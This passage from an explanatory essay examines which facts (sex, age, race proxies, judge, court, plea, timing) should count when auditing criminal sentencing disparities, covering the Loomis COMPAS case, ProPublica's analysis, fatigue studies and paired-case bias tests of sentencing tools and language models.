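The neutrality rule would stop the Commission from writing a score based on sex or income into its guidelines, but it doesn't bind the states. In their legal review, Nguyen and colleagues found state regulations, including some in Pennsylvania and California, that list age and sex among the permitted inputs for risk tools.

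The best reply to Starr is that officials who ignore sex would treat women too harshly. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which explains the method of a 2016 news investigation in Broward County, Florida, found that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. The company that made COMPAS, then called Northpointe, offered a separate version for women, but Broward didn't use it. Starr answers that the beer law could have been defended in the same way, since a single drinking age of 21 would have punished young women for young men's driving. That is a fair reading of the cases, but it still allows women to be treated too harshly.

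The case for using poverty is much weaker, because facts about jobs and schooling may add little to a prediction. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) report in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that simple models using only age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as complicated ones on several datasets, including Broward's. If so, a tool can drop questions about jobs and schooling with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropping age would reduce accuracy more.

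Starr ran a small experiment to test another of the defenders' claims, that a score merely informs the judge. People sentenced two fictional defendants who had committed variations of the same crime. Those who saw risk scores gave the riskier defendant more time, even though the facts suggested that he was less to blame, while those who saw no scores gave the other man more. She calls the result tentative, since judges in real cases might behave differently.

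### Inputs that stand in for race

Race can still influence a risk tool that leaves it out. *Beyond Intent*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, lists inputs to risk tools that tend to be strongly correlated with race, such as marital status, neighbourhood, childhood experiences and relatives' criminal records.

Suppose a tool adds two points if a defendant's parent has been to prison, and this is true of 40 of 100 Black defendants and 15 of 100 white defendants. The average score rises by 0.8 points for Black defendants and 0.3 points for white defendants, even though race is not an input. Each additional input that is correlated with race makes the inputs together a better predictor of race. If they predicted race perfectly, excluding race itself would make no difference.

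Some of these facts also predict reoffending, but a parent's prison record, like the defendant's own, can reflect unequal policing. An auditor who adjusts for the parent's imprisonment accepts it as a reason for the score, and so will find no gap in the example above.

Federal equal protection law gives a defendant little help in challenging proxies, because he must usually prove a discriminatory purpose, as Warren McCleskey had to. The exceptions are open racial classifications and obvious pretexts. A tool that openly counts sex therefore faces closer review than one that picks up race indirectly through parents' prison records. *Beyond Intent* proposes borrowing a test from jury selection, under which a large racial gap and a process open to abuse can be enough to make the state justify itself. The note concedes that prosecutors in jury cases have easily supplied race-neutral reasons, but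 the change might still force states to learn how their tools work.

### What the Wisconsin court allowed

The leading case on sex as an input to sentencing tools is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores, and gave him two sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

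Loomis argued that counting sex in the scores violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, so the two sides couldn't agree on how COMPAS used sex. Loomis believed being male raised the score. The state believed COMPAS assessed everyone the same way and then ranked each person against others of the same sex. If men's raw scores are generally higher, ranking a man only against other men would instead make him look less risky than ranking him against everyone.

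The court found no violation under either account. It reasoned that a tool that ignored the difference between men and women would misclassify both, so including sex made the tool more accurate and had no discriminatory purpose. It also held that Loomis hadn't proved that the judge actually relied on sex.

The accuracy argument fits Loomis's account better than the state's, because ranking women only against women could give the same score to a man and a woman with quite different chances of reoffending. The ruling also does not answer Starr's main objection. Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren*, an equal protection case, but he brought no equal protection claim, and the court decided only the due process question.

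The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores within limits. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with COMPAS scores must warn that the formula is secret, that scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, that some studies suggest the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk, that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers didn't design it for sentencing.

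Judges may still use scores to divert low-risk people from prison, to help assess whether supervision would work, and to set its terms. Allowing diversion is hard to reconcile with the ban on using scores to decide who goes to prison, because a slightly higher score can then send someone to prison who would otherwise have been diverted. The court also upheld Loomis's sentence, although the judge had mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation. The judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without them, and the court accepted that he had given them little or no weight.

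Under these limits, an auditor in Wisconsin can adjust for COMPAS scores when auditing supervision terms, because a score is a lawful reason for those terms to differ. An audit of sentence length that adjusted for the scores would excuse longer sentences based on them, even though the court forbade using scores to lengthen sentences.

Secrecy remained an obstacle after *Loomis*. According to the legal review by Nguyen and colleagues, COMPAS's owners imposed strict confidentiality terms on an expert witness, Cynthia Rudin, in *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a federal case in New York.

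### ProPublica and Northpointe

Two months before the *Loomis* ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the best-known audit of COMPAS. It opened with two people arrested for petty theft in Broward County. Brisha Borden, who was Black, had a juvenile record of misdemeanours and received a high-risk score of 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, who was white and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, received a 3. Prater went on to commit a serious theft, while Borden had no new charges two years later. The comparison made the racial disparity vivid, but Borden was also much younger, at 18 to Prater's 41.

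ProPublica used logistic regression to separate race from other factors among 6,172 defendants scored in 2013 and 2014. The model estimated the chance of a medium or high score, adjusting for age, sex, number of earlier offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether police arrested the person again within two years. A second regression did the same for COMPAS's violence score, with 4,020 defendants. The table converts ProPublica's coefficients into percentages. It starts from a white man aged 25 to 45, charged with a felony, with no earlier offences and no new arrest, and changes one fact at a time.

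| Fact changed | Chance of a medium or high general score | Chance of a medium or high violence score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 10% |
| Black instead of white | 26% | 17% |
| Under 25 | 45% | 71% |
| Over 45 | 5% | 2% |
| Female | 21% | 5% |
| Three earlier offences | 33% | 14% |

ProPublica reported from these regressions that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher general score, and 77% more likely to get a higher violence score. Those percentages apply to the baseline defendant in the table. For a man with five earlier offences, the general-score model gives about a 45% chance of a higher score if he is white and 57% if he is Black, a relative increase of 26%. Age has a much larger effect than race, especially on the violence score.

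The regression adjusts for age and sex, so the 45% excludes any racial difference in scores that arises because one group is younger or has a larger share of men. This adjustment is sensible for testing whether scores respond to race. But treating the 45% as a measure of unfairness assumes that youth and sex are acceptable grounds for a higher score, and Starr rejects that assumption for sex.

Rudin and colleagues used the same county's data to try to reconstruct how COMPAS uses age. They found the lowest scores at each age, assuming these belonged to people with no other risk factors. The reconstructed effect of age was steep among young adults and flatter later, although the maker's documentation described it as a straight line. After subtracting this effect, they found that the scores didn't necessarily depend on race. They say ProPublica's result fails because ProPublica assumed a straight-line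 effect of age.

ProPublica sorted people into three age bands, so that description isn't quite right, but the bands are coarse enough for the criticism to matter. In the reconstruction, the age part of the general score falls by about 0.8 points between 25 and 45, twice as much as between 18 and 25. ProPublica's model treats everyone from 25 to 45 as the same age, so if the Black defendants in that band were younger on average, some of the effect of age would show up as an effect of race. Nobody outside the company can check the reconstruction, and Rudin and colleagues call it a conjecture.

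Even if they are right, the defence works only for someone who accepts age as an input. They also found that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. A critic who thinks courts shouldn't punish youth would see that as evidence against both models.

ProPublica's other main finding, which did not require regression, was that COMPAS had given medium or high scores to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. It had given low scores to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants who did reoffend. Northpointe disputed the analysis, saying its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both races. ProPublica's own figures largely support this, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended.

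Both sides were right by their own definition of fairness, as Humerick, in *Reprogramming Fairness*, explains, and no adjustment to the tool could have satisfied both. The arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of its flagged members who reoffend, and *s* the share of its reoffenders whom the tool flags. Then

false alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s

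In Broward County, the rearrest rate, *p*, was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The formula gives a false alarm rate of 45% for Black defendants (1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72) and 23% for white defendants (0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52). If *v* (the share of flagged defendants who were rearrested) and *s* (the share of rearrested defendants who were flagged) were the same for both groups, the group with the higher *p* would still have a higher false alarm rate. Unequal policing can raise *p* for one group because *p* counts new arrests.

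### Asking the public

An auditor who measures whether similar people get similar scores has to decide whether age, sex and race count toward similarity. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, tried to settle this with an experiment. They used an online platform to recruit people in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree, and 234 passed the attention checks.

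Each participant saw 14 pairs of real Maryland defendants with similar criminal histories. A model had rated one person in each pair as likely to be rearrested for a violent offence and the other as unlikely, and the participant judged whether that difference was fair. One group saw only criminal history. The other three groups also saw the defendants' race, age or sex.

| Facts shown | Share of judgements that the difference was fair |
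|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| Criminal history and race | 55.9% |
| Criminal history and age | 58.5% |
| Criminal history and sex | 54.2% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues still concluded, mostly for legal and practical reasons, that a measure of similarity should count age and sex and ignore race. Courts review age classifications leniently. Some judges also give young offenders lighter treatment, and counting age could reveal a judge who does so unevenly. Both age and sex are associated with violence. For race, they imagined two defendants who differ only in that one is Black and rated high risk and the other is white and rated low risk. Almost everyone would call that unfair, and a measure that counted race as a difference might miss it.

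The race argument is persuasive, but the experiment doesn't support it, since the results for race were much like those for age and sex. The design also makes the results hard to interpret. The researchers planned to exclude a trait if showing it made people more willing to call different scores fair. However, in 10 of the 14 pairs, the two people differed in age group, sex and race. If participants who saw a 20-year-old and a 44-year-old thought different scores were fair, they may have considered the two people different, which is a reason to include age.

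Participants' written explanations show the same pattern. Sixty-six mentioned age, and 62% of those used it to justify calling the difference fair, often because a younger person has more years left to offend. Only 13 mentioned race, and none used it to justify a difference in scores. The explanations were optional, so they represent only the participants who chose to write them.

The same participants gave much clearer answers when asked what a prediction model should use: 91.5% accepted criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race. Most rejected age and sex, which Nguyen and colleagues recommend counting in an audit. These views are compatible, because a person can object to a tool that scores men higher and still want an auditor to compare men with men.

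Surveys like this can help a legislature choose among inputs that the law permits and can show which choices would damage public trust in the courts, but they can't establish that a trait is legally relevant. Most participants rejected age as an input, yet a judge may still weigh a defendant's youth under section 3553(a). Similarly, *Bearden* would still be law even if most people in a survey approved of counting poverty.

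## Judge, court, plea and timing

The judge, the court district, the plea and the hearing date describe how a case was handled, unlike age and sex, which describe the defendant. Meyer and colleagues list all four as legally irrelevant, but the hearing date can determine which rules apply, and a guilty plea can lower the guideline range.

### The judge

No federal rule makes the judge's identity a reason for a longer sentence, but it has long affected sentences. *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions* (Cohen and Yang, 2019) cites research finding that the sentences of two typical federal judges differed by 17% of the average sentence before the federal sentencing guidelines and by 11% a few years after they took effect. Later studies found that the differences grew again after *Booker*.

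Cohen and Yang tested whether the party of the president who appointed a judge changes how the judge treats Black and female defendants. To identify the judges, they linked the Sentencing Commission's files to records that a research centre had obtained through freedom of information requests. They matched about half of the cases from fiscal years 1999 to 2015, or 546,916 sentences by 1,398 judges. The matched cases were more serious than average, with a mean sentence of 59 months against 47 in the full files.

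Most federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents should see similar defendants within the same court. The data fit this. Black people made up 29.8% of the defendants before Republican-appointed judges and 28.7% of those before Democratic-appointed judges. Within a court and year, the defendants' recorded traits taken together did not predict which party's appointee heard their case.

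| Difference in sentence, after adjustment | Democratic-appointed judges | Republican-appointed judges |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants compared with non-Black defendants | 4.6 months longer | 7.6 months longer |
| Women compared with men | 11.8 months shorter | 13.9 months shorter |

Cohen and Yang adjust for the type of offence, criminal history, plea, age, education and several other facts, but deliberately leave out the offence level. The racial gap in final offence levels was 0.18 levels wider in cases before Republican-appointed judges, so the level partly depends on who the judge is. When they held the final level constant, the difference in the racial sentencing gap between Republican-appointed and Democratic-appointed judges fell from three months to 1.6 months.

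Random assignment makes the three-month difference much more credible than the gaps themselves. The 4.6-month gap could reflect more serious conduct that the analysis doesn't measure, but both kinds of judge see the same mix of conduct, so unmeasured conduct can't easily explain why their gaps differ. The difference still doesn't prove prejudice, because Republican-appointed judges would have a wider racial gap if they punished drug dealing more heavily regardless of race and more Black defendants faced serious drug charges. The results by offence are consistent with this explanation, since the two kinds of judge differed in their racial gaps by 3.9 months in drug cases and only 0.1 months in firearms cases.

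The difference between Republican- and Democratic-appointed judges' racial sentencing gaps grew from 2.4 months in the years just before *Booker* to 4.7 months in the years just after, when judges had more discretion. Over that period, Democratic-appointed judges narrowed their own racial gap, and Republican-appointed judges didn't become harsher towards Black defendants.

Pina-Sánchez and colleagues advise researchers never to adjust for a judge's traits when estimating discrimination. A judge's age, race or politics may affect how prejudiced the judge is, so adjusting for them would remove some of the prejudice the researcher is trying to measure. They make two exceptions in their notes. Judge traits are useful in studies of how prejudice works, and where courts don't assign cases at random, judge traits raise the same problems as court traits.

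How much this mistake distorts the result depends on how the auditor adjusts. Suppose a courthouse has two judges who receive cases at random. One gives everybody 24 months, and the other gives group A 24 months and group B 30. The average gap is three months. If the auditor simply adds the judge as a variable, the regression compares A with B before each judge, finds gaps of zero and six months, and again averages them to three. The result is misleading if the auditor also lets the gap vary by judge and then reports one judge's gap as the gap for the whole courthouse. A reader of the study by Cohen and Yang could make this error with its 4.6-month gap, which applies only to Democratic-appointed judges. Across all the judges, their estimates imply an average gap of about 6.3 months. The gap was 6.4 months in a version that adjusted for the court and a few judge traits instead of for each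 individual judge, so the choice made almost no difference.

When cases are randomly assigned, adjusting for the judge has little effect on the average gap, good or bad. Without random assignment, group B might appear more often before the severe judge, and adjusting would remove that disadvantage from the result. The advice against adjusting is a sound default, though "never" is too strong.

A model that predicts harsh sentences would lose useful information if it left out the judge. A defence lawyer using it wants to know the chance that this client will get an unusually long sentence from this judge, whatever the cause. Meyer and colleagues included judges for that reason, although their model gave almost no weight to the party of the president who appointed the judge. This doesn't contradict Cohen and Yang's finding that the effect of party depends on the defendant's race, because the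 model combined party with region, and the judge's race with the defendant's race, but not party with the defendant's race.

### The court

Judges in one courthouse usually draw from the same pool of cases, but the mix of cases varies between courts in different places because crime does. Local policy differs too, as with the fast-track deals in border districts, and a judge may lawfully consider how common an offence is in the area. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues cite research finding that caseload, voting patterns and population density affect both how severe a court is and how large its ethnic gaps are. The district is therefore partly a legally relevant factor and partly an irrelevant one, and the data have no column that separates the two.

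If minority defendants more often live in cities, and city courts sentence differently from rural ones, an audit that leaves out the district will count a difference between places as a difference between groups.

Adjusting for the offence level can also cause collider bias, described earlier for the firearm enhancement, because the level can depend both on a defendant's group and on the court's mix of crime. In an invented example, a city court and a county court each sentence 100 people from group A and 100 from group B. Neither court discriminates, but the city court gives everyone 12 months more than the county court does for the same offence level.

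| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High level, city court | 60 people, 60 months | 90 people, 60 months |
| High level, county court | 20 people, 48 months | 60 people, 48 months |
| **High level, both courts** | **57.0 months** | **55.2 months** |
| Low level, city court | 40 people, 36 months | 10 people, 36 months |
| Low level, county court | 80 people, 24 months | 40 people, 24 months |
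| **Low level, both courts** | **28.0 months** | **26.4 months** |

An auditor who adjusts for offence level but not for the court will find that group B gets sentences 1.8 months shorter at the high level and 1.6 months shorter at the low one. This gap comes entirely from the comparison, not from favouritism. Each court saw equal numbers from each group, so group and court were unrelated until the auditor sorted people by offence level. Members of group A seldom reach the high level in the county, so three-quarters of group A's high-level cases are in the severe city court. Members of group B often reach it in both places, so only 60% of group B's high-level cases are in the city. Adjusting for the court as well brings the gap to zero. If the two courts had added about a month and a half to every group B sentence, the first audit would have found almost no gap.

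Adding the court to the regression also has drawbacks. It removes from the measured disparity the extra months that a group serves because it more often faces severe courts, and it can hide prejudice where one group makes up most of a court's defendants. Suppose 95 of every 100 defendants in a border court are Hispanic and its judges are hostile to Hispanic defendants. Only five of every 100 defendants are non-Hispanic and available for comparison, so the court will appear severe toward everyone.

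Pina-Sánchez and colleagues treat the district as an optional control, which can be added or removed like the final offence level. An audit can report the gap with and without the district control and explain how the two differ. The gap within districts comes closer to measuring how judges treat the people they sentence, while the gap without the district control is closer to what a group experiences across the country. Collider bias can distort this national figure if the audit also adjusts for offence level. An auditor who wants the national figure should also report it without adjusting for offence level, or at least say whether differences in caseload between courts are likely to raise or lower it.

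### The plea

"Plea" can refer to at least four facts, and they have different legal standing.

| Fact | Legal standing | What the sentencing data contain |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for accepting responsibility | Part of the guideline calculation | The levels subtracted |
| Guilty plea or trial | Evidence for the credit | Yes or no |
| Written plea agreement | A document, with no effect on the range by itself | Whether the Commission received it |
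| Bargaining over charges and facts | Largely at the prosecutor's discretion | Only the result |

Cohen and Yang found that sentences were 72 months shorter after a guilty plea than after a trial, with the type of offence and criminal history held constant. The gap fell to 24 months when they also held the final offence level constant, so about two-thirds of it is linked to the offence level.

People who pleaded guilty had final offence levels about six levels lower than people who went to trial, and the credit for accepting responsibility accounts for at most three of those levels. Their base offence levels, which judges set before any credit, were about two levels lower. Other adjustments account for the remaining level. People who plead guilty may have committed less serious versions of the same crimes, or prosecutors and defence lawyers may have agreed to leave out some of what happened.

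The man with 450 grams of cocaine and a pistol is an example of the second possibility. If the prosecutor agrees to describe the amount as 390 grams and the judge accepts it, the base offence level falls from 22 to 20 and the final level from 21 to 19, which lowers the range from 46–57 months to 37–46. The Commission's data then show 390 grams, so an auditor who adjusts for offence level will compare him with men who really had that amount. Meyer and colleagues' model has the same gap, which they attribute to the secrecy of plea talks and poor records of how charges change between the start of a case and the sentence.

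Courts may reward a guilty plea with leniency, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Corbitt v. New Jersey* (1978), but they may not punish a defendant for exercising the right to a trial. Auditors can't tell the two apart from sentence data, because a 24-month reward and a 24-month punishment produce the same gap between defendants who plead guilty and those who go to trial.

Leaving the plea out of an audit can create a false racial gap. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues cite evidence that Black defendants plead guilty less often than white defendants, so they less often receive the lawful sentence reduction. But if Black defendants go to trial because prosecutors offer them worse deals, adjusting for the plea removes the effect of those offers from the measured gap. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues class a guilty plea as a fact settled before the judge acts, which is reasonable in an audit of judges.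 It is less reasonable in their federal drug study, which treats prosecutors and judges as joint decision-makers. In that study, trial was associated with sentences 2.26 times as long in the basic model, but only 1.10 times as long once the model included the final offence level and the other discretionary factors.

An audit of judges can adjust for the plea and for the credit given for pleading guilty, and check separately whether judges grant that credit equally often to defendants from different groups who plead guilty. If an audit of the whole process adjusts for either, it should also show the result without the adjustment, and it needs records from before plea bargaining began. The written plea agreement is a poor substitute for data on the plea, the credit or the earlier stages of the case, because a defendant can plead guilty without one.

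### The date of the sentence

The timing variable with the clearest legal effect is the date that determines which edition of the guidelines applies. Because of the new loss threshold, the $8,000 fraud described earlier adds two offence levels at a hearing on 30 October 2026 and none on 2 November, and this difference is intentional. The date of the crime can also matter, because the Supreme Court held in *Peugh v. United States* (2013) that a judge can't use a newer manual if it would raise the range for a crime committed before that manual took effect.

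Meyer and colleagues usefully separate the manual's year from the date of the sentence. Once their model accounted for the manual, the year and month of the sentence had zero weight. In other periods, the year would matter for legal reasons even under the same manual. *Booker*, decided in January 2005, changed what judges could do but left the manual unchanged, so an audit that covers that month should treat sentences before and after the ruling as decisions under different law.

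Government Technology reported that the model uses the time of day when a court heard the case. The paper lists the month, and the model couldn't have used the hour because the Commission's data don't record it. Cohen and Yang note that the Commission's files after 2003 don't give the exact day either. The evidence about tired judges comes from other data.

### Tired judges

The best-known study is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pessoa, 2011). It covers 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days, mostly on requests for parole. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took two food breaks, which divided the day into three sessions. Prisoners won about 65% of cases at the start of a session. The share fell to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

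The pattern held among prisoners with similar files. Male prisoners with no earlier prison term and a place in a rehabilitation programme won 52% to 63% of the time when they were among the first three in a session, depending on how long they had served. Among the last three, they won 9% to 27% of the time. Danziger and colleagues suggest that making decisions tires judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Favourable rulings did take more work. They averaged 7.4 minutes, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long.

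The explanation requires the order of cases to be arbitrary. Danziger and colleagues argue that it was, because judges didn't know what the next case would be and the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in a published reply the same year that lawyers' arrival times can't explain the placement of prisoners without lawyers. They reported that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break and that, within each session, prisoners without lawyers usually went last. These prisoners made up about a third of cases and won about 15% of the time, compared with about 35% for prisoners with lawyers.

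By those figures, representation can explain at most 20 percentage points of the 65-point fall in the success rate, even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and none at the end did. The reply shows that the order wasn't random and makes the original figure hard to accept as a measure of fatigue, but it doesn't show that fatigue had no effect.

Andreas Glöckner proposed another explanation in 2016. A judge who wants to stop at a certain time will avoid starting a long case just before the break. Favourable rulings take longer, so the cases heard in the last few minutes will mostly be refusals, even if the judge is no more tired than at the start. The judge would have to guess which cases will be long, but Danziger and colleagues say that a clerk provided the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared.

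Two of the original researchers later revisited the question with new data from the same parole system, covering 2005 to 2008. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) again found that judges refused parole more often the further they were from their last break, though the pattern was weaker. It remained when they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer and when they analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately. Eleven other recorded facts about the cases were balanced across the order of hearings. The researchers also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges were aiming for a fixed session length. This is the best evidence for the effect, but an independent test in another parole system would be valuable.

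In the other well-known finding, Kyoungmin Cho, Christopher Barnes and Cristiano Guanara reported in *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers* (2017) that US federal judges gave sentences about 5% longer on the Monday after clocks go forward in spring, when people have usually lost sleep. Their data, from 1992 to 2003, included only twelve such Mondays, so a few large cases on one of them could change the result.

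In *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?* (2018), Harvard law professor Holger Spamann reanalysed the data. He found that the result was statistically significant only because of how the original team transformed the sentence lengths and which cases they left out. With better methods, he found no significant effect in the same twelve years. A second measure of harshness pointed the opposite way, and in new data from 2004 to 2016, sentences on those Mondays were on average shorter.

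The decline within a session still holds in a weaker form for parole hearings in Israel. It shouldn't be generalized to federal sentencing, where a judge usually knows the case in advance, starts from a guideline range and doesn't decide in six minutes. Even a real timing effect needn't mean that judges ignore the law. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* interprets a strong influence of irrelevant factors as a sign that the judge has only weak preferences about the relevant ones. On that view, a food break would matter most in cases the judge could easily have decided either way.

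An auditor who knows the hour of each hearing should check who gets the late slots before deciding whether to adjust for the hour. If the order of cases is unrelated to race, judges' fatigue makes sentences less consistent but doesn't create a racial gap. If a court hears prisoners without lawyers last, and one racial group can less often afford lawyers, tired judges sentence a larger share of that group. Adjusting for the hour would then remove the effect of fatigue from the measured gap.

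## Testing a tool by changing one factor at a time

An auditor can test a sentencing tool directly by submitting a case, changing one fact, submitting it again and comparing the two results. This wouldn't work with a judge, who would remember the first file. An auditor who studies judges has to compare different cases, which may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

Because the two copies differ in only one fact, most of the problems with court data disappear. Unrecorded cooperation with prosecutors can't distort the comparison, because it appears in neither copy. If the case includes a firearm enhancement, both copies include it, so the auditor doesn't have to decide whether to adjust for it. Any systematic difference in the tool's output comes from its response to the changed fact, which is direct discrimination if that fact is race.

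Paired cases can also test a tool whose formula is secret. In *Loomis*, the parties disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Anyone with access to the software could have entered the same answers for a man and for a woman and compared the scores. Most of the recent research applies the method to language models, because even their developers can't tell by inspecting them how they weigh the facts of a case.

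### The procedure

The auditor describes the case of the man with 450 grams of cocaine and a pistol, and asks a model for a sentence in months. A second description keeps the drug weight, the gun, the four criminal history points and the credit for accepting responsibility the same, and changes only the defendant's name, to one that suggests a different race.

The auditor then submits each description many times, because a language model's output is partly random and the same description may give 48 months once and 54 the next time. Suppose the answers to one description have a standard deviation of six months. With 50 runs of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 6 × √(2/50), or 1.2 months. If the changed factor had no effect, a one-month gap could still easily occur by chance, but a gap of three months or more would occur in only about one audit in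 80. Detecting a one-month gap with the same confidence would take 450 runs of each version. The auditor also needs many different cases, since a result from one cocaine case may not hold for fraud cases.

For yes-or-no decisions, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, write the test as an equation. They divide the facts of a case, x, into relevant facts S and irrelevant facts Z. A model f passes if

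f(x) = f(O(x))

for every operation O that changes only Z. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changes. They wrote 3,000 fictional cases in ten fields, one of which was criminal justice, and tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Changing names or other demographic details flipped 2.2% of decisions on average, and no field exceeded 4.7%. To estimate how often decisions would change anyway, they made 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym. About 5% of those decisions flipped, so changing a name had no more effect than changing a comma.

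That result makes a large bias based on names unlikely in these models, but it can't exclude a small one because each model judged only ten pairs for each kind of change in each field. The flip rate also doesn't show which group the changes favour. If 40 decisions in 1,000 pairs change, the flip rate is 4%, which is below the noise baseline. Those changes are probably noise if 20 favour each group, but they show bias if all 40 go against the Black defendant.

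A good control isolates the change the auditor cares about. In a hospital setting, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) describes swapping a patient's gender and name together, then each separately, and replacing one Black woman's name with another's. The last swap shows how much changing the name matters when race and gender stay the same.

### Sixty-five irrelevant facts in Chinese judgments

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) applied the method to sentence length in *LLMs on Trial*. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and listed 65 facts, which they call labels, that should not affect a sentence. The labels have 161 possible values in total, so one version of each judgment for each value gives 177,100 cases. Legal experts had marked where many of these facts appeared in the judgments, so the team could replace those passages and leave the rest unchanged. They also added facts that Chinese judgments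 rarely record, such as sexual orientation.

The labels fall into four groups, with procedure treated as seriously as the crime.

| | Demographic | Not demographic |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Sex, ethnicity, age and education of the defendant; age of the victim | Date, time and place of the crime |
| Procedure | Age and sex of the judge, prosecutor or defence lawyer | Level of the court, length of the trial, whether the public could attend or watch online |

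Hu and colleagues recognised that a label's relevance can depend on the crime. A defendant's occupation usually shouldn't matter, but it may be relevant in a bribery case, so they excluded such cases when testing that label.

They gave the cases to 16 models, mostly small or medium-sized, and calculated three measures. Inconsistency is the share of judgments for which the sentence changes when a label changes. Bias is a change in a consistent direction, which they estimated with a regression:

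ln(sentence + 1) = γ + Σ αⱼ · valueⱼ + Σ βᵢ · judgmentᵢ + ε

The sentence is in months. Each judgment has its own term, β, so the regression compares only versions of the same judgment, and α measures how much a particular value of the label changes the sentence. The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, compares how far the model's sentences are from the human judges' sentences for different groups. If a model gives men 100 months and women 200 when the real sentence for both is 150, it is biased by sex, but its errors are equally large for both.

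Testing 96 label values at the 5% level would produce about five significant results by chance, so the team checked whether each model had more than chance would explain. In the main analysis, which used the least random setting, 14 of 15 models did. Fourteen of 15 also had significantly unequal errors. On average, changing a label changed the sentence in more than 15% of judgments.

The demographic labels produced much more bias than the others, and procedural labels slightly more than substantive ones. Where a defendant's sex mattered, models were generally more lenient to women. Where household registration mattered, they tended to be harsher to people registered in rural areas. Earlier researchers had found both patterns in human courts. A defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, and a victim's age in only one. Neither newer nor larger models were fairer.

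The models that predicted real sentences more accurately also had more biases, as expected if models learn the courts' habits along with their sentencing levels. These results don't suggest that any of the models would be usable for sentencing. The average error was about 65 months, and the average percentage error was 219% of the real sentence. Because a prediction can't fall short by more than 100%, many predictions must have been far too long.

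The inconsistency figure is the least informative of the three, because the formula doesn't subtract the changes that would occur if someone submitted the identical case twice. The bias result is stronger, since random changes wouldn't keep moving sentences in the same direction. But a count of significant labels doesn't show how many months each label adds. Randomness can also hide bias. When the team raised the models' temperature, the setting that controls how random their answers are, inconsistency rose and the number of significant biases fell. A vendor could therefore make a tool look less biased by making its answers more random.

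### A relevant fact and an irrelevant one

A tool that sentenced everyone to 50 months would pass every test described so far. To catch it, an auditor also has to change a legally relevant fact and check that the sentence changes. The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn used this design on human judges before anyone tried it on language models.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether he could be convicted only if he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Half the judges received a precedent that said this was not required, which favoured upholding the conviction. The other half received one that said it was. The researchers also varied how the general behaved. In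 one version he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while in the other he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

In an experiment with judges, the precedent had no detectable effect, while the defendant's character had a large one, although no judge mentioned it in the written reasons. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. Spamann and Klöhn (2024) repeated the experiment with 91 students at elite US law schools and got the opposite result, which they report in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*

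In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, running each of the experiment's four versions 25 times. The table shows the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the rates and differences they report.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | 31 judges | 91 students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
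| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Overturning | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Overturning | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent favoured upholding them and 76% when it didn't. The defendant's character made no significant difference. The model followed the law more closely than the judges did, although it upheld most convictions either way. The judges' percentages are uncertain because only about eight judges saw each version.

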